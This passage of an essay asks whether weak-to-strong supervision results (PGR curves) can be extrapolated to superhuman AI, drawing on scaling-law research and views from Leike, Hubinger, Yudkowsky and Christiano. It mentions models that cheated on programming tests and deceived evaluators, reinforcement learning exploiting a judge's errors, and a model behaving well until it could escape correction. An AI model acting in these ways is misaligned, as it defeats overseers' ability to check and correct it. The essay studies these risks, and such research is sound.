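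Wei and colleagues suggest an explanation, though they did not test it. Each task may contain a distractor, a competing task that leads to a different answer. One prize task asks for the first digit of "998+109" read as text, which is 9. A small model can neither add nor follow the instruction, so it guesses. A medium-sized model may add the numbers and answer 1, the first digit of 1,107, while a large enough model would ignore the sum. PaLM still got worse with size on this task, but one worked example in the prompt stopped the decline. Even on the tasks where performance recovered, the largest model was often no better than the smallest.

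An improving trend can also reverse. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports that performance first improved with model size and then declined on a prompt-injection task, which tests whether a model ignores instructions inserted into its input.

A strong student also has two competing tasks, answering the question and imitating its supervisor. PGR could rise with student size and then fall once larger students master imitation, or larger students could get better at telling the two tasks apart. The inverse-scaling results include trends that reverse in both directions, so they do not favour either outcome.

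Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that allows for such turns:

y = a + b · x^(−c₀) · ∏ (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢ·fᵢ)

Here x is the scale and y the measure of performance. Without the product, this is an ordinary power law with a limit at a. Each term in the product adds a break at scale dᵢ, where the slope changes by cᵢ, and fᵢ sets how gradual the change is. Of five formulas tested on larger scales than those used for fitting, this one gave the best forecast on 69% of image tasks and 75% of language tasks.

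However, the formula generally needs data from around a break to forecast what follows it. Caballero and colleagues trained a small model to add four-digit numbers, and its performance changed abruptly at about 415 training examples. They could forecast the rest of the curve only with results from runs of at least 720 examples. Even in a simulation without noise, they needed data up to 415 examples. They conclude that if a sharp break lies far enough beyond the largest measured scale, no existing method can forecast performance after it.

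A curve with one break has six unknown constants, but experiments with language models rarely include many model sizes. For many tasks in the published GPT-3 results, seven model sizes were too few to forecast the eighth accurately. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) notes that most forecasting methods also fit a single best curve, without estimating how wrong it might be.

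### Which kind of curve PGR is

The loss forecast for GPT-4 predicted the quantity that training directly reduces. In weak-to-strong experiments, training reduces the student's error against the weak labels, while PGR depends on the student's accuracy against the true labels. A perfect forecast of the training loss would therefore show how well a larger student will match its supervisor's labels, but not how often its answers will be correct.

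Accuracy is also harder to forecast than loss. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the difficulty on multiple-choice tests to the probability that models assign to the wrong answers. Suppose a model assigns 40% probability to the right answer on a four-choice question. It gets the question right if the other answers have 30%, 20% and 10%, but wrong if they have 50%, 8% and 2%. A forecaster therefore also has to predict how the probability of each wrong answer will change. The same problem arises in chess, and would arise in most of the work that people want to supervise, but not on two-choice questions, where the wrong answer gets whatever probability is left.

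None of the weak-to-strong studies described above registered a forecast of PGR for a larger student and then tested it. Bao and colleagues came closest with a formula that passed its test, but they had fitted it to students both smaller and larger than the one in the test. A better test would be easy to run with an open model family. Researchers could fit a curve to the smaller students, publish a prediction for the largest, and only then train it.

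Until such tests succeed, PGR curves look more like performance on the inverse-scaling tasks than like GPT-4's loss, because they depend on which of two competing tasks the model performs. Even if the tests succeed, they will show only that the curves hold on tasks with an answer key. Burns and colleagues left such extrapolation as an open question. They do not think good benchmark results alone could justify trusting a method when the stakes are high, and they want a thorough understanding of when and why it works.

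### How much recovery would be enough

A correct forecast of PGR would still leave premise 5, that the share recovered is what safe supervision needs. Take a supervisor with 60% accuracy and a ceiling of 95%. A student with a PGR of 0.8 scores

60 + 0.8 × (95 − 60) = 88%

and so makes 12 errors in 100 judgements. With a PGR of 0.97, the most that Anthropic's automated researchers achieved, it would make about 6. Even with a PGR of 1 it would make 5, because the ceiling model makes them too.

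Whether 12 errors in 100 are acceptable depends on the job. Suppose the student checks programs for dangerous code, one program in 1,000 is dangerous, and the student misclassifies 12% of both the dangerous and the safe programs. Out of 100,000 programs, it would miss 12 of the 100 dangerous ones and raise about 12,000 false alarms. The student might be useful if people reviewed everything it flagged, but not as the only safeguard.

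The error rate can also rise sharply when another model trains against the judge. If each harmful program independently has a 12% chance of passing, there is a 92% chance that at least one of 20 will pass. If the judge wrongly passes only 1%, the chance is 99% after 500 attempts. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect because it makes a model more likely to repeat whatever the judge rated highly, so it finds the judge's errors even when they are rare on an ordinary test set.

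In the ideal case that Burns and colleagues describe, the judgement elicited from the student would be robust enough to serve as a reward model. In the least demanding case, people could ask the student individual questions, such as whether a statement is true or a program has a security flaw, and use the answers to develop a better method. They would also elicit several related concepts and check that the answers agree. This puts much less pressure on the student's judgement, but people would still have to decide which answers to believe.

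### What OpenAI's plan assumes

In the original paper, Burns and colleagues plan to align the first model that can automate alignment research, then have it work out how to align its successors. They list four main assumptions apart from the size of the gap and the robustness of the elicited concepts.

Some researchers assume that base models, which have only been through pretraining, will be highly intelligent but have no long-term goals and so no hidden aims. Even some pessimists largely accept this. Evan Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, puts the chance that pretraining alone leads to catastrophic misalignment at 1 to 5%, down from 5 to 10% two years earlier. He expects a model that learns only to predict text to remain a predictor. But future models may acquire many of their abilities through reinforcement learning after pretraining. If so, there might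 be no base model that has the abilities people want to elicit and still lacks goals.

The extrapolation also assumes that the concepts people care about, such as honesty, will be natural to the model, and that the model will extend them to new cases in ways people would endorse if they understood everything the model understands. John Wentworth's hypothesis that neural networks tend to develop "natural abstractions" gives some theoretical support to the hope that such concepts are easy to elicit. But agreement on familiar cases is weak evidence about unfamiliar ones, and no experiment can measure what people would endorse if they understood far more than they do.

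The plan also depends on gradual progress, because moderately superhuman models must exist long enough to finish the alignment research before a much more powerful system arrives. Even a perfectly measured PGR curve could not confirm that they will, since this depends partly on timing.

Finally, Burns and colleagues assume that nobody has to settle hard philosophical questions about human values first. Critics object that a superhuman researcher will probably face such questions itself, and that people might not be able to tell whether it had answered them well. One could reply that the plan only has to avoid egregiously catastrophic outcomes, and that people could limit the researcher to less controversial goals, such as curing diseases.

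### Evidence from models that people can still check

Jan Leike expects to learn a good deal from current models. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he writes that he grew nervous in 2025, when models trained with much more reinforcement learning cheated on programming tests and deceived evaluators. Over the next six months, fairly simple changes to training made Anthropic's models considerably better behaved. The evidence comes from automated audits, in which one AI tries to provoke misconduct in another and a separate model judges the result. He calls this measure very imperfect but the best available.

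Leike does not extend this trend to superintelligence. He describes today's alignment work as "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce, and he calls the superhuman case unsolved. His optimism depends on the nearer goal of a trusted model that matches people at alignment research. He expects researchers to be able to follow such a model's work because it is in their own field. PGR matters to him as a score that the model could optimize, and this use doesn't require extrapolating PGR across a wide gap.

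In a comment published with the essay, a reader argues that checking this research will be harder than it sounds. The research requires judgement at every stage, from structuring the code to choosing which results to plot, so reviewers cannot pick out the doubtful parts and check only those. Like Bowkis and colleagues, the reader also worries about errors shared by copies of one model. Leike suggests having models replicate the most interesting findings many times, but this would remove only chance errors, not shared ones.

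Whether models are becoming more aligned is also disputed. The March 2026 blog post *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* describes more capable models as also more aligned on several measures, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. Sceptics point out that developers train away whatever misbehaviour they can detect, so measured alignment would improve even if hidden problems did not become rarer. Defenders of the trend reply that tests and monitoring, though imperfect, put some limit on hidden problems.

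Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, also considers current models quite well aligned, but he disagrees about what this proves. He argues that as long as people can inspect a model's behaviour and see whether something is wrong, they can keep correcting the training until the fault disappears. Once a model's work is too complex for them to check, they lose that feedback. In his view, models up to late 2025 had posed only the easy version of the alignment problem, and even the misaligned ones were easy to catch because they often wrote out their bad intentions.

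He therefore wants evidence that does not depend on extending a trend in behaviour. One source would be "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately give a known flaw to test whether a training method removes it. This still requires extrapolation, because a method that works on flaws people built might fail on flaws that arise in some other way. Another source would be interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. He expects a model's behaviour to get harder to judge as the model becomes more capable, but he sees no fundamental reason why its thinking must get harder to inspect.

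### Whether each step stays small

Critics of Hubinger's argument reply that developers could reach the hard case in small steps, through a chain of aligned models. They add that one misaligned model is unlikely to gain decisive power, so developers can learn from their failures as other engineers do. Hubinger answers that a misaligned model could do lasting harm without taking over, because developers will probably use it to design its successor. He also thinks the steps between models are getting larger, because progress is exponential.

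Whether the steps are growing depends on the unit used to measure them. Ratings based on direct comparisons between models have risen roughly in a straight line over time, which suggests steps of constant size. The main evidence for exponential growth comes from METR, an organisation that estimates the length of tasks a model can complete half the time. That length has doubled at fairly regular intervals.

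One critic argues that the step from one model to the next can stay the same size even if time horizons double regularly. Suppose a model succeeds on half of all one-hour tasks, and a two-hour task consists of two independent one-hour parts. The model would complete 25% of the two-hour tasks, and a successor with twice the time horizon would complete 50%. After another doubling, the two newer models would again complete 25% and 50%, this time of four-hour tasks. Hubinger replies that many tasks, including overseeing a more intelligent system, do not divide so neatly. The argument depends on whether supervision itself gets harder from one model to the next, which neither side has measured.

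### Only one attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the most radical objection to extrapolating. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that an AI able to overpower humanity differs in kind from one that is not. Researchers can study only the weaker kind before they have to rely on their methods with the stronger kind, and if the methods then fail, nobody will survive to try again. Yudkowsky had argued in 2022 that greater intelligence is itself a drastic change of conditions, because it gives a system new options in the world and new ways of thinking. On this view, PGR measured on weaker models provides little evidence about the dangerous case, even with many data points.

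In a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano agreed that there will be a first critical attempt, but he expected researchers to learn a great deal before it through ordinary trial and error. This does not make him less critical of RLHF.

Others reply that developers only need methods that carry over from one version to the next, not methods that work on both GPT-3 and a model several generations later. Yudkowsky's defenders answer that success at every earlier step would not help if a later system became able to act on its own aims and escape correction. If a model strategically behaved well only until it could safely stop, any trend based on its earlier behaviour would break at that point.

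The disagreement is mostly about whether dangerous systems will fail in ways already seen in weaker ones. If so, early experiments are valuable even though the last attempt must be free of mistakes. Otherwise, more measurements on weaker models will not help much. Weak-to-strong experiments cannot settle this, because they only include models that people could safely test.

### Whether pessimism needs less support

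The optimistic inference needs all five premises, so small doubts add up. If each premise were 90% likely and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be 59%. Being 90% confident in the conclusion would require about 98% confidence in each premise. The premises are probably not independent, since one regime change could break several at once, so the chance that all five are true could well be higher than 59%. Burns and colleagues note that such dependence also has a drawback, because alignment plans that look different often rely on closely related assumptions. A second plan may then fail for the same reason as the first.

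If a premise is false, the curves are no longer a guide, and human supervision could work better or worse than they suggest. Predicting that RLHF will scale poorly also means extending a curve, the nearly flat one for reward modelling, which comes from naive finetuning of models no larger than GPT-4. The inverse-scaling results show how badly that can go, since most of those discouraging trends reversed when the models became a few times larger. A confident prediction of failure therefore needs much the same kind of support as a confident prediction of success.

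The claim that RLHF *may* scale poorly requires only that nobody has good evidence that it scales well, and nobody has such evidence for tasks that people cannot check.

This weaker claim can be enough to justify caution. Suppose that wrongly relying on human supervision would do 1,000 times as much harm as an unnecessary delay. Waiting is then better whenever the chance of failure is above one in 1,000, even if supervision would very probably work. An optimist can dispute this ratio, for example because a less careful developer might use the delay to get ahead. But someone who expects weak supervision to succeed can still agree with the pessimists that PGR curves are not yet a good enough reason to rely on it.
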